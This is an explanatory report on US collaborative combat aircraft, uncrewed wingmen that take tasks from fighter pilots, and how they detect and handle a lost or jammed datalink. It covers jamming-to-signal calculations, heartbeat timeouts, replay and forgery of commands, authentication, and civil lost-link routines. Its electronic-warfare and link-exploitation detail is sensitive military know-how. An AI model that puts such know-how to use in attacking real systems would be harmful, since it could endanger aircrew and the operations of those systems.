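# What autonomous combat wingmen do when the datalink is lost or jammed

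## Combat wingmen and the link to the pilot

A combat wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with crewed fighters and takes tasks from a pilot. The US Air Force calls these aircraft collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) and uses the same name for the programme that buys them; newspapers often call them "loyal wingmen". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the service wants them to fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare (such as jamming enemy radars) with minimal direction from the crews they accompany. Much of their appeal is that the Air Force can buy more of them than crewed fighters, and losing one does not mean losing a pilot. The exact price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, puts it at no more than a third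 of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million.

A wingman's controlling pilot is the person who currently has authority to give it tasks, and usually sits in one of the fighters. The pilot sends orders over a datalink, a radio connection that also carries the wingman's reports back. This connection can fail, and an enemy who cannot shoot the wingman down may still be able to block it. The wingman has "lost link" when it has received no valid command signal for longer than a set time. The more the wingman relies on the pilot to fly, the more serious this is.

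### Tasks instead of remote control

The crew of a remotely controlled drone steers it from a ground station. They watch video from the aircraft, move a stick and throttle, and see the result a moment later, so the link has to carry a steady stream of small corrections. A fighter pilot is too busy flying their own aircraft to steer a combat wingman this way, so they send it tasks instead, such as "patrol here" or "follow that track" (a track is the running record of one object's position and movement). The wingman's onboard autonomy software turns these tasks into manoeuvres and sensor actions without continuous human input, working out the headings, heights and speeds.

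In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot did this with a CCA in flight for the first time. The pilot gave high-level instructions to a YFQ-44A, the CCA that Anduril builds, and the software aboard turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot directed a single aircraft and did not fly it directly. It is hard to judge how much the software decided for itself because, as Singsit's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (2026) points out, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the software.

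An exercise with an older aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger, gives a better idea of the commands a pilot can send. The Avenger is a General Atomics jet drone that the Air Force uses as a stand-in for CCAs. According to BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, an F-22 directed it through coordinated manoeuvres, flight between waypoints, a combat air patrol and an engagement with an airborne threat.

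These orders differ in how long they stay useful. Anderson (2025), in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, describes software that translates human intent into action, where the intent can range from a specific command to a general objective. A wingman completes a command to turn onto a new heading within seconds. An order to patrol an area for forty minutes still applies for another thirty-nine if the link fails after one minute, but it leaves far more for the software to decide.

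### What the datalink carries

The Air Force has not published a list of the messages that pass between a fighter and a CCA. Perhaps the best public substitute is a test that General Atomics announced on 27 May 2026, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The pilot of an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 through a satellite in low Earth orbit. The pilot sent orders to manoeuvre and to change coordinates, and the drone sent back responses along with its location, altitude and velocity.

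A wingman in combat would need to exchange more than that. According to Breaking Defense's *The autonomous CCA wingmen of 2030 may look nothing like today's assumptions*, current Pentagon guidance, in a document the article does not name, lets the aircraft choose its flight path but requires a human pilot to authorise any attack on a target. If that is the rule, a pilot who has not authorised the attack in advance has to do so over the link. Sensor tracks probably cross it too. Anderson sketches a mission in which a reconnaissance drone finds a target and notifies a fighter pilot, who then sends a new task to an armed CCA nearby. The wingman would also need to report its fuel and health, because nobody can sensibly order an hour's patrol without knowing whether the aircraft has an hour's fuel.

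| Direction | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot to wingman | Tasks, and changes to them | F-22 and F-35 demonstrations |
| Pilot to wingman | Consent to use a weapon | Inference from the rule that Breaking Defense describes |
| Wingman to pilot | Responses, position, altitude, velocity | General Atomics' account of the F-35 test |
| Wingman to pilot | Sensor tracks | Inference from Anderson's reconnaissance example |
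| Wingman to pilot | Fuel and aircraft health | Inference from what a pilot needs in order to assign tasks |

Much of a combat wingman works without the datalink. The aircraft carries its own flight controls, engine, sensors and autonomy software, as well as a contingency plan, which is the set of instructions it follows after losing the link. A wingman that loses its datalink should therefore keep flying steadily. It can no longer receive new orders, new permissions or information from other aircraft, and the pilot no longer receives its reports.

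Navigation falls between the two groups. The equipment is aboard, but satellite navigation needs an outside signal, which an enemy jamming the datalink may well be jamming too. Matthew Milas, president of Honeywell Defense & Space, told Breaking Defense that without an alternative that resists jamming, "you're just throwing metal at an object". His company sells to this market, but a contingency plan that sends the aircraft to a particular place does depend on an accurate position.

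### Tethered and untethered, approval and supervision

Writers on combat wingmen sometimes use the terms "tethered" and "untethered" loosely. In this report, a tethered wingman works closely with one fighter and depends on frequent orders from it, while an untethered one carries out a task with only occasional human contact. Anderson describes the same range without those labels, from a "loyal wingman" that works directly with another fighter to a platform that receives infrequent mission updates. He treats an aircraft's place on that range as dependent on the mission, so the same aircraft might fly tethered in the morning and untethered in the afternoon.

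Distance from the pilot is a poor guide to how much a wingman depends on its link. The MQ-20 in the F-35 test was beyond line of sight of its pilot but still took orders by satellite. The effect of losing the link depends on how soon the aircraft needs the next message. A wingman that keeps station on a fighter using that fighter's position reports has a problem almost at once, while several minutes of silence may be normal for one on a long patrol.

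How the human takes part in a decision is a separate matter from the tether. In one arrangement, usually called human "in the loop", the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In the other, often called "on the loop", the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. The two can look much alike when the link is good and the pilot is attentive. If the link is lost, a machine that needs approval doesn't take the proposed action, but one that acts unless stopped goes ahead without the human safeguard, because the person can no longer reach it.

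Published descriptions of CCAs confuse these labels. Breaking Defense writes that a pilot must authorise each engagement but calls this "on the loop", comparing it with the Patriot air-defence system, which operates with a lot of autonomy because incoming missiles leave no time to wait for a human. Anderson likewise describes a human "on the loop" who authorises any attack. Both describe approval, at least for weapons, but use the term for supervision. What happens when nobody answers a request for approval is therefore a better guide than the label to what a wingman may do after losing its link.

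One aircraft can also combine the two arrangements: it may need approval to launch a missile but not for its flight path. Breaking Defense calls it an open question whether one fighter pilot can meaningfully supervise several wingmen in the middle of a fight, even when the link is working.

### How human wingmen manage without a radio

Air forces have had to deal with wingmen losing radio contact for as long as aircraft have carried radios, and they do so mostly by planning before take-off. The flight leader briefs the task, the area, the timings, the fuel level at which each aircraft must turn for home, what to do if a radio fails, and a place and height at which to meet if the formation splits up.

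A pilot whose radio has failed but can still see the formation typically moves in close, rocks the wings and uses hand signals, and another aircraft leads the way home. A pilot who is alone can fly to the agreed rejoin point. Pilots can alert controllers to the failure by setting the transponder (the device that answers air traffic control radar) to code 7600. For jamming, American aircrew use the code word "chattermark" as the signal to begin the radio procedures they briefed, such as changing frequencies.

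The detailed rules vary by aircraft, and some of the manuals are public. The U.S. Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026) has no release restrictions, and compliance with it is mandatory. The Air Force's F-22 manual has separate sections on tactical formation and radio procedures.

An autonomous aircraft closely resembles a human wingman in that its pre-briefed task, with the area, time limit and conditions set before link loss, serves the same purpose as the human's briefing. Pilots are also used to silence that is not a fault, since they sometimes keep radio silence to avoid detection, a practice called emission control.

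A human wingman without a radio can still see the leader rock their wings as a signal. They also heard the reasons for the plan at the briefing, so when the situation changes they can make a fair guess at what the leader would now want. Nothing public shows that a CCA can do either, and its designers have to write down in advance much of what a flight leader can leave unsaid.

### The programmes in late 2026

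The American programme has the most public detail on how pilots control the aircraft. Its first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A; the Y marks a prototype, and the production versions drop it. The Air Force gave both companies development contracts in April 2024, and both aircraft began flight testing in 2025. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and flights of that type stopped for about six weeks, until a software fix. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that on 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts covering the first three lots, for a combined total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

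In September the Air Force raised its target to at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026), and it eventually wants about 1,000. A General Atomics aircraft arrived at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada the same month for further test and evaluation. By the end of November both types had fired a live missile (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The Air Force has scheduled both for the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026).

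Other forces are at earlier stages or have published less. Breaking Defense lists early US Navy design contracts for a carrier-based wingman, a Marine Corps project with Northrop Grumman and Kratos, and European efforts from Airbus and the German start-up Helsing. Turkey and Australia have fired missiles from such aircraft. China paraded several designs in Beijing in September 2025.

Controlling drone wingmen from another aircraft is a newer development than the drones themselves. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over Nevada, which Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes as a first for the CCA effort. The tablet worked with a computing module in the F-22 that can accept new software, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A second flight pairing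 an F-22 with an MQ-20 followed in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. That month the YFQ-42A flew a semi-autonomous mission of more than four hours, but its operator was on the ground.

Crewed fighters flew alongside both CCAs in the summer of 2026 but did not control them (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). In October, one F-22 controlled one YFQ-44A in flight. This pairing matters most for now because the Air Force plans to team CCAs with the F-22 first. None of the published accounts of these flights mentions a lost or jammed link.

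The Air Force also hasn't chosen its autonomy software, which it buys separately from the airframes. In June it gave Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace six months each to improve their versions. It then plans to keep one or two of them for another six months and make a final choice in summer 2027. If the contingency plan runs in that software, the way the production aircraft will behave after losing the link may not yet be final, let alone public.

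Military Times (2026) summed up the idea behind combat wingmen as pilots delegating tactical tasks to drones while keeping command authority. That description fits while the datalink works. Suppose an F-22 pilot sends a wingman to patrol well ahead of the formation, and the link fails ten minutes later. The pilot has already chosen the patrol area and perhaps set a time limit, but can no longer move the patrol, approve or refuse a shot, or call the aircraft home.

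## How a link fails and how the aircraft notices

The first sign of a failed link is that messages stop arriving. Possible causes include jamming, distance, an obstacle, broken equipment, the loss of the fighter, and a pilot who has stopped transmitting on purpose. The cause matters because a good response to one can be a bad response to another. If a hill is blocking the signal, the wingman can climb and try again, but if the pilot is keeping quiet to avoid detection, climbing and transmitting may give away both aircraft.

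### Six causes of silence

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the link uses, so a receiver can no longer pick out the friendly signal. Because jamming affects only receivers, an enemy who jams the wingman's receiver cuts off the pilot's orders, but the wingman's reports may still get through.

Distance weakens a link more gradually. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so in open air, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter.

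Most links between aircraft also need a clear line from one antenna to the other. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) points out that more transmitter power does not help without one. Mountains and the curve of the Earth can both block the line. By the usual approximation, two aircraft at 10,000 metres can be about 820 km apart before the horizon comes between them, but a wingman at 300 metres drops below the horizon of a ground station with a ten-metre mast at about 85 km. In a steep turn, the wingman's own wing or fuselage may also block the line to the fighter for several seconds.

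Equipment on either aircraft can fail or be set up incorrectly. For example, a working radio loaded with the wrong encryption key cannot decode any messages. The fighter may also stop transmitting because it has crashed or been shot down, or because the pilot is keeping radio silence under emission control.

The table lists what the wingman's receiver would probably pick up in each case, based on how radios work in general. No published CCA design confirms it.

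| Cause | What the wingman would probably pick up |
|---|---|
| Jamming | Strong noise on the link's frequencies |
| Distance | A signal that fades gradually |
| Terrain or the wingman's own body | A sudden drop, which may end when the wingman turns or climbs |
| Fault in the wingman's radio | Background noise or nothing, and perhaps a failed self-test |
| Fault in the fighter's radio | Background noise only |
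| Loss of the fighter | Background noise only |
| Emission control | Background noise only |

The loss of signal alone does not show whether the fighter's radio has broken, the fighter has been destroyed or the pilot is deliberately silent. Other evidence can narrow down the cause. A terrain map and the fighter's last known position may show that a ridge lies between the two aircraft, another aircraft may still be in contact with the pilot, or the pre-flight briefing may have specified a period of radio silence. This evidence is not conclusive, and more than one cause may be involved. For example, a link that survives jamming in level flight may fail when the wingman banks and its antenna points away from the fighter.

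Some designs don't try to find out why an aircraft has dropped out. *Coordinated Coverage and Fault Tolerance using Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020) describes a group of drones in which each one keeps a list of its neighbours and changes a neighbour's entry from 1 to 0 when it drops out. The group then treats that drone as unrecoverable. This is reasonable if the others only have to cover the gap. It would be a poor rule for a wingman, which could treat its pilot as dead when only the link had failed.

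Outsiders often can't identify the cause afterwards either. The US Air Force flew a Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie drone with a payload for translating between the datalinks of an F-22 and an F-35. According to Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI*, connectivity failed after take-off, but the drone still flew semi-autonomously with the fighters. The article gives no reason for the failure.

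### How much jamming a link can withstand

Whether jamming succeeds depends on how strong it is at the receiver compared with the friendly signal. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. In free space, where nothing blocks or reflects either transmission, it is:

J/S = (jammer radiated power / friendly radiated power) × (link distance / jammer distance)²

The link distance is measured from the friendly transmitter to the receiver, and the jammer distance from the jammer to the same receiver. Radiated power is the transmitter's power multiplied by its antenna's gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates power toward the receiver. The square appears because each signal spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance.

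The course slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* derive the same relation with the signal on top, dividing the power received from the signal's transmitter by the power received from the jammer. The receiving antenna's gain cancels out, which is valid only if the antenna receives equally well from the directions of both transmitters.

The formula also assumes that the jamming and the signal have the same bandwidth, or width of frequency range. According to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, only the jamming power inside the receiver's band counts. A jammer that spreads its power evenly over a band ten times as wide as the receiver's wastes nine-tenths of it.

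In an invented example, a fighter radiates 200 W towards a wingman 20 km away, and a jammer 200 km from the wingman radiates 100 kW. The jammer has 500 times the power but is ten times as far away, which reduces its received power by a factor of 100. The jamming therefore arrives five times as strong as the fighter's signal (J/S = 5).

That doesn't necessarily break the link. Suppose this radio tolerates a J/S of 10. A practice problem in the Academy's slides uses a more tolerant radio, which works until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal. Radios tolerate jamming in two main ways. In frequency hopping, both ends jump between frequencies in an agreed sequence, and a jammer that doesn't know the sequence must chase the signal or spread its power thinly. In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter uses a code to spread the message over a wide band. The receiver applies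 the same code to recover the message, which also spreads out the jamming.

J/S doubles from 5 to 10 when the link distance grows by a factor of the square root of two, so the example link breaks at about 28 km. The wingman can lose contact by drifting 8 km farther from the fighter, even if the jamming doesn't change. It can recover the link by moving back, which is known as burning through the jamming.

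Warrington calculates this break-even distance, at which the signal matches the jamming, for radios near the ground, where reflections make signals weaken with the fourth power of distance. Moving the jammer from 4 km to 3 km away shortens it from about 2.5 km to 1.9 km. His distances don't apply to high-flying jets, but a closer jammer shortens their links in the same proportion.

An antenna that favours the fighter's direction changes the result far more. If the wingman's antenna has 20 decibels (dB) less gain towards the jammer than towards the fighter, which is a factor of 100, J/S falls from 5 to 0.05.

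| Change to the example | J/S over 20 km | Distance at which jamming breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 28 km |
| Jammer moves in to 100 km | 20 | 14 km |
| Jammer spreads its power over ten times the bandwidth | 0.5 | 89 km |
| Antenna has 20 dB less gain towards the jammer | 0.05 | 283 km |

The last distance is the maximum range if jamming is the only limit. When jamming is this weak, the receiver's own electrical noise, which the formula leaves out, may limit the range further, as may the horizon and terrain. A stronger transmitter helps against noise but can't restore a blocked line of sight.

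The 20 dB also depends on the positions of the wingman, the fighter and the jammer. The wingman's antenna can easily favour the fighter when the jammer is ahead and the fighter is behind, but not when both lie in nearly the same direction. Some antennas create a "null", a direction from which they receive almost nothing, and steer it towards the jammer. Argos Press' *Tactical Electronic Warfare* warns that such antennas are of limited practical use when friendly units change position rapidly, as jets in combat do.

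### Different links, different weaknesses

Link 16, the common datalink of US and allied forces, hops between frequencies and broadcasts in every direction. Any network member within range can receive it without aiming an antenna, which suits aircraft that turn hard and often. General Atomics has controlled its MQ-20 test drone in flight over Link 16, according to Shephard Media's *Avenger UAS controlled in flight using Link 16*. But the broadcast also reaches the enemy, and J. Michael Dahm writes in *Disconnected by Design*, a 2025 policy paper for the Mitchell Institute, that advanced sensors may readily detect and locate Link 16 transmissions. An antenna that receives equally from all directions also lacks the 20 dB advantage in the example.

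The F-35's Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) sends a narrow beam from one aircraft to another, so more of the transmitter's power reaches the receiver and less goes where an enemy might intercept it. To aim the beam, each aircraft needs to know roughly where the other is, and after a long silence that information may be out of date. Re-establishing the link could then mean sweeping a beam across the sky, which takes time and may reveal the searching aircraft.

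MADL is also not a ready option for the first CCA pairing, because in 2010 the Air Force cancelled plans to fit it to the F-22. Stassis does not name the datalink that the F-22 used to direct a YFQ-44A in October. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a concept in which fighters direct CCAs by low-power radio or optical links. An optical link uses light, which cloud can disrupt but a radio jammer can't.

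Satellite links can reach aircraft beyond the horizon. In the F-35 test described earlier, the pilot reached the MQ-20 through satellites in low Earth orbit. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that this reduces dependence on line-of-sight radio and on older satellite systems. Not counting equipment delays, a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, compared with a few thousandths of a second for a satellite 550 km up. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a survey of civil drones, prefers a direct control link because of this delay and keeps the satellite as a backup. *Beyond SATCOM* (Logan and Heck, 2026) also lists jamming, false signals and cyber intrusion among the weaknesses of commercial satellite communications.

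A relay is another aircraft that passes messages along. In the example, a single 40 km link has a J/S of 20 and fails. A relay halfway along it, also 200 km from the jammer, splits it into two 20 km links, each with a J/S of 5, and both work. The Mitchell Institute (2026) proposes combining communications relays on tanker aircraft with a mesh of cheap drones, so that the network loses capacity gradually under attack. Relays can also join otherwise incompatible links. Janes reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did this during a simulated electronic attack in its DyNAMO programme. However, every relay gives the enemy another transmitter to find, and a wingman that depends on a single relay loses contact with the pilot if that relay is lost.

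A wingman with several kinds of link can switch between them. Military planners call an ordered list of these options a PACE plan, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. RTX's BBN Technologies has automated the switching in a system called PACE4ACE. *RTX's BBN demonstrates self-healing tactical communications system for contested environments*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a demonstration in which the software moved traffic to other radio links when jamming disrupted the high-capacity ones, and four sites kept their applications running. In the company's statement, published by ASDNews, its lead researcher claims that "critical data never disappears, even under jamming". That is a strong claim to base on four sites, and the demonstration did not involve a combat wingman.

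Switching can also leave the wingman with a poorer connection. A low-bandwidth backup link might carry "return to the tanker" but not continuous sensor tracks. Dan Moran of Cubic Defense, which sells military communications equipment, writes in *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) that jamming often pushes units onto less secure alternatives and exposes them to detection. An enemy might therefore jam the best link to push the wingman onto one that is easier to locate.

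### Where the controller sits

A fighter pilot could hand control of the wingman to a crew in a larger aircraft or a ground station. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* favours control from the cockpit when plans must change quickly, as in air-to-air combat, and from a command centre when many forces have to act together, as in a campaign against supply lines. Cockpit control in missions like air-to-air combat needs high-capacity links with little delay.

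The choice also sets the length of the link, and so its exposure to jamming. A fighter 20 km away has the short link of the worked example, but its pilot faces the same dangers as the wingman and may be shot down or have to stop transmitting just when the wingman needs an order.

A larger aircraft, such as an airborne radar plane, can stay farther back. If it transmits the same 200 W from 200 km behind the wingman, J/S at the wingman rises from 5 to 500, fifty times what the radio tolerates. An antenna with 20 dB less gain towards the jammer brings J/S back to 5. A larger aircraft also has room for a stronger transmitter and larger antennas, so the longer link can work, but it depends much more on that equipment.

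A ground station is safer from air combat, but over long distances it needs a satellite or a relay. In his Mitchell Institute paper, Dahm expects China to attack these long links and the sites that support them from the start of a war. He therefore recommends small groups of aircraft that communicate with each other and can fight without the wider network. He also expects CCAs to still need a connection to crewed aircraft, because current autonomy cannot replace a pilot's decisions. If he is right about both, the short link to the fighter will matter most.

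### Silence on purpose

Aircraft may have to stop transmitting even on that short link. Dahm argues that combat aircraft near a capable enemy will often be unable to reply to headquarters or request information, because transmitting could reveal their position. They can still receive, so headquarters could broadcast orders and intelligence from far away, and the fighters could process them and pass instructions to nearby CCAs by very low-power, directional radio. A broadcast is also hard to stop at its source, so the enemy has to jam each receiver. But headquarters gets no reply, so it can't tell which aircraft received the order.

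Emission control makes it harder for a wingman to detect a lost link by checking for regular transmissions from its pilot. If the fighter transmits every second to keep the link alive, it is no longer silent. If it transmits once every five minutes, the wingman must wait more than ten minutes before treating the link as lost, to allow for two missed transmissions. At 250 metres per second, a typical jet speed, the wingman would fly 150 km in ten minutes.

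Planned silence is easier to handle because the wingman can carry a timetable and switch to a longer timer when the silence begins. A pilot who suddenly finds an enemy nearby may not have time to send a short "going silent" message. The wingman then has to treat emission control as a possible explanation it cannot confirm.

### From a missed message to lost link

The timers in current combat wingmen are not public. Open designs for small drones show the usual method, but their timer settings would suit few military jets.

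Detection begins with a heartbeat, a short message sent mainly to show that the sender is still there. Many small drones use MAVLink, a free standard for messages between a drone and its ground station. According to *MAVSec* (2019), a MAVLink drone generally sends a heartbeat every second. The receiving system counts them. *Enabling Continuous Operations for UAVs with an Autonomous Service Network Infrastructure* (2020) describes a device as connected if a set number of heartbeats arrive within a set time.

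The second part is a timeout. In the small-drone design in *DesCert* (2022), the drone begins its lost-link response after three seconds without a heartbeat. A combat wingman's timer should restart only when a valid message arrives from an authorised controller, over any link. Otherwise, noise or a stray signal could keep the timer from running out.

A heartbeat shows that a message got through, but not that the link is good enough to use. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) treats complete signal loss, long delays and missing packets (the small pieces into which a network divides data) as separate problems. A wingman could number its messages and count the gaps, measure how long a reply takes, and compare the signal with the background noise. If these measurements are poor but some messages still arrive, the link is degraded. The wingman might then stop sending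 bulky sensor data and keep the remaining capacity for orders.

The last part is a delay before the wingman declares the link restored. Without one, a signal that comes and goes would make the wingman switch repeatedly between obeying the pilot and following its contingency plan. *DesCert* requires five seconds of communication without loss. It also requires the drone to treat the link as unreliable after three failures, or "strikes", even if the link comes back.

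A longer timeout causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of a real link failure. Suppose the sender transmits one heartbeat each second and the radio loses 10% of them at random. Three in a row will go missing about once every 18 minutes. If jamming raises the loss rate to 30%, that happens about every 50 seconds, although most messages still arrive. At that loss rate, requiring ten misses in a row cuts the false alarms to roughly one every 67 hours. In practice, losses tend to come in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than calculated here.

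An enemy can also exploit false alarms. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) considers a drone that hovers whenever communications briefly fail. An attacker who knows this can jam the link to hold the drone in place, then shoot it down or capture it. A jet can't hover, but it has a similar weakness if it always starts the same manoeuvre after three seconds of noise.

A long timeout has the opposite problem, because the wingman behaves as though the pilot could still redirect it until the timer expires. At 250 metres per second, it covers 750 metres in three seconds and 15 km in a minute. A single timer for everything is a poor choice because a wingman in close formation has to react much sooner than one on a long patrol.

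### When only half the link works

Warrington separates complete loss from jamming that blocks messages in one direction only. A link can become one-way simply because one aircraft is nearer the jammer. With the radios from the example, if the wingman is 100 km from the jammer and the fighter is 16 km farther away, J/S at the wingman is 12.8, above the limit of 10, so the pilot's orders don't arrive. J/S at the fighter is about 9.5, so the wingman's reports still get through, and the pilot's display shows a healthy aircraft that doesn't respond to orders.

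Conversely, if the wingman's transmitter fails, it may receive an order and carry it out while the pilot, seeing no reply, assumes the order was lost and gives the job to another aircraft. A heartbeat in one direction can't reveal either problem. Each message needs to include the number of the last message its sender received, so that the other aircraft can tell what got through. An aircraft that can no longer receive won't get this information and has to rely on its timer.

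A two-way link can also mislead. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough (2026)* tests drone control over a 5G mobile network and finds that the usual signs of connection can stay normal when commands arrive too late, with gaps or altered. Suppose a pilot orders a turn to avoid a missile battery, and the order arrives 20 seconds late. By then the wingman has flown another 5 km, and the turn may take it towards the battery. Orders can also arrive in the wrong sequence, so that "cancel" comes before the instruction it was meant to cancel.

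The remedy is to give each order a number, a time of issue and an expiry time. The wingman can then reject an order that is out of sequence or too old. Expiry times should differ, because some orders stay useful much longer than others.

Forgery is harder than jamming because the attacker has to produce a message that the wingman accepts. MAVLink 2, the current version of the standard, can add a signature to each message. The sender calculates the signature from the message, a timestamp and a secret key stored at both ends, so if someone without the key changes the message, the signature no longer matches. Signing authenticates the message but doesn't encrypt it. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* reports that some users of small drones leave signing off because this makes equipment easier to connect. Military links presumably have stronger protection, but the details for CCAs are not public.

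### Checking who is back

Authentication matters most when a link reappears. While the link is working, each new message has to fit a recent history of message numbers, positions and replies, so an impostor has a lot to match. After ten minutes of silence, that history is out of date. New contact may come over a different link or from a different aircraft, and the first order may legitimately tell the wingman to abandon what it is doing. An enemy who can jam the link can create this situation at will, then stop jamming and send a false order.

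An enemy who can't break the code can still record a genuine command, such as "turn west", and replay it later in the flight with its valid signature. The timestamp should reveal the replay, but only if the wingman's clock is right. Many systems set their clocks by satellite navigation, so the clock could drift if the enemy jams the satellite signal as well.

A challenge works without an accurate clock. The wingman sends a random number that it has never used before, and the controller uses the secret key to calculate a reply. A recording of an old reply fails because it was calculated from a different number. After a correct reply, the wingman can report its position and current task, so that the pilot doesn't issue orders based on where it was ten minutes ago. It can then accept new tasks.

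A correct reply proves only that the sender has the key. The sender may be an enemy using captured equipment, or a friendly pilot with no authority over this wingman. The wingman needs a list, loaded before the flight, of who may take control if the original fighter is lost, and in what order.

Strict authentication checks can also block legitimate orders. A wingman whose clock has drifted too far would reject its own pilot's timestamped orders. Designers can let it accept older timestamps after a long silence, but this gives an enemy more time to replay a recorded order. Or they can have the wingman send a challenge that the pilot must answer, but transmitting it risks revealing the wingman's position.

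## Waiting, reconnecting or returning to base

When its lost-link timer runs out, a wingman's cautious options are to wait, try to regain contact with the pilot or return to base. Remotely piloted aircraft have followed fixed routines like these for years, mostly in airspace where the main danger is a collision. Wingman designers can borrow much from those routines, but some of the features that make them safe in peacetime would help an enemy in war.

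### Fixed routines in peacetime airspace

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. Its 2016 notice to controllers, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, sets out what a lost-link procedure should include at a minimum: a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures, and places to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible. The operator programs the procedure into the aircraft in advance. When the link fails, the transponder may automatically switch to code 7400, which is reserved for uncrewed aircraft that have lost their link. The controller then looks up the aircraft's procedure and keeps other traffic out of its way. The FAA later moved the notice's contents into its standing order for controllers.

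Controllers need the aircraft to be predictable because they can't tell it to turn. They have to move everyone else instead, according to *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues. The aircraft also can't meet the usual "see and avoid" rule because it has no pilot aboard to spot other traffic (FAA, 2013). Britain has now adopted code 7400 too. Flightradar24 reports that if a drone departs substantially from the route its operator briefed, controllers treat it like any unknown aircraft.

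George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012) found that manufacturers and operators each used their own lost-link routines, which made the aircraft harder for controllers to predict. The FAA recorded the differences in long waivers, one aircraft type at a time. In 2023 the American standards body RTCA published common guidance for civil aircraft, DO-400, which does not bind anyone until the FAA adopts it. Martin Koschel of Reliable Robotics, who contributed to DO-400, says in Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link* that everyone nearby should be able to trust the aircraft's behaviour without knowing its type or operator. International rules are further off, since a commission of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has recommended postponing ICAO's operating standards for remotely piloted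 aircraft to November 2030, according to the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA.

Sakakeeny and colleagues describe the routine as a timeline. Once the link has deteriorated for a set period, the aircraft declares it lost and switches its transponder to code 7400. An ICAO working paper puts that period at 30 seconds near an airport and four minutes elsewhere. The aircraft then usually keeps to its current route for a while, so that controllers and other pilots have time to react. After that it may continue along its planned route, divert to another airport or hold at a designated point. If the link returns, the pilot and the controller have to agree how the aircraft will go back to normal flight.

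The NASA team also simulated 99 uncrewed flights into a busy cargo airport in Texas, with traffic taken from the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights, and counted how often the uncrewed aircraft came too close to the others. The team assumed that a lost link never came back. That is a sensible worst case for a cargo drone, but a wingman may lose and regain its link many times in one flight, so its plan needs more ways to reconnect with the pilot.

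### A sequence of cautious responses

No contingency plan for a CCA is public, so the table is a reconstruction. It combines the civil routine with steps a wingman could take to find its pilot again.

| State | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | The lost-link timer runs out | The link returns, the holding time ends or a known threat lies ahead |
| Move to regain the signal | The holding time ends, and fuel and threats allow a search | The link returns or the search reaches its limit of time or distance |
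| Orbit at an agreed point | The search fails, or the plan leaves it out | The link returns, the waiting time ends or fuel falls to the return level |
| Rejoin the formation | The wingman locates the formation and the plan allows it to approach | A pilot takes control or the formation moves out of reach |
| Return to base | Fuel falls to the return level, the waiting time ends or a fault develops | The aircraft lands, or a pilot takes control while it has fuel for a new task |
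| Divert | The base is closed or out of reach | The aircraft lands elsewhere |
| End the flight | No safe landing place is within reach, or the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area | The aircraft is down |

A wingman would not have to go through these states in order. If its fuel falls to the return level while it is searching for the signal, it should return straight to base.

Holding course does little harm when the gap is short. A fighter that blocks its own antenna while banking may be back in contact within seconds, and a wingman that has already turned away will find it harder to rejoin. But at 250 metres per second, holding course for ICAO's four minutes would take the wingman 60 km, possibly over a missile battery that the pilot meant to steer it around. The holding time should therefore be shorter when the aircraft is flying towards danger.

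The best way to regain the signal depends on why it was lost. If the Earth's curve is blocking it, the wingman can climb. Going from 300 to 3,000 metres extends its line of sight to a ground station from about 85 km to about 240 km, but also exposes it to more distant enemy radars. If the signal is being jammed, the wingman can fly towards the fighter. In the earlier jamming example, the link broke at 28 km, so a wingman that has drifted out to 35 km needs about half a minute to get back into range.

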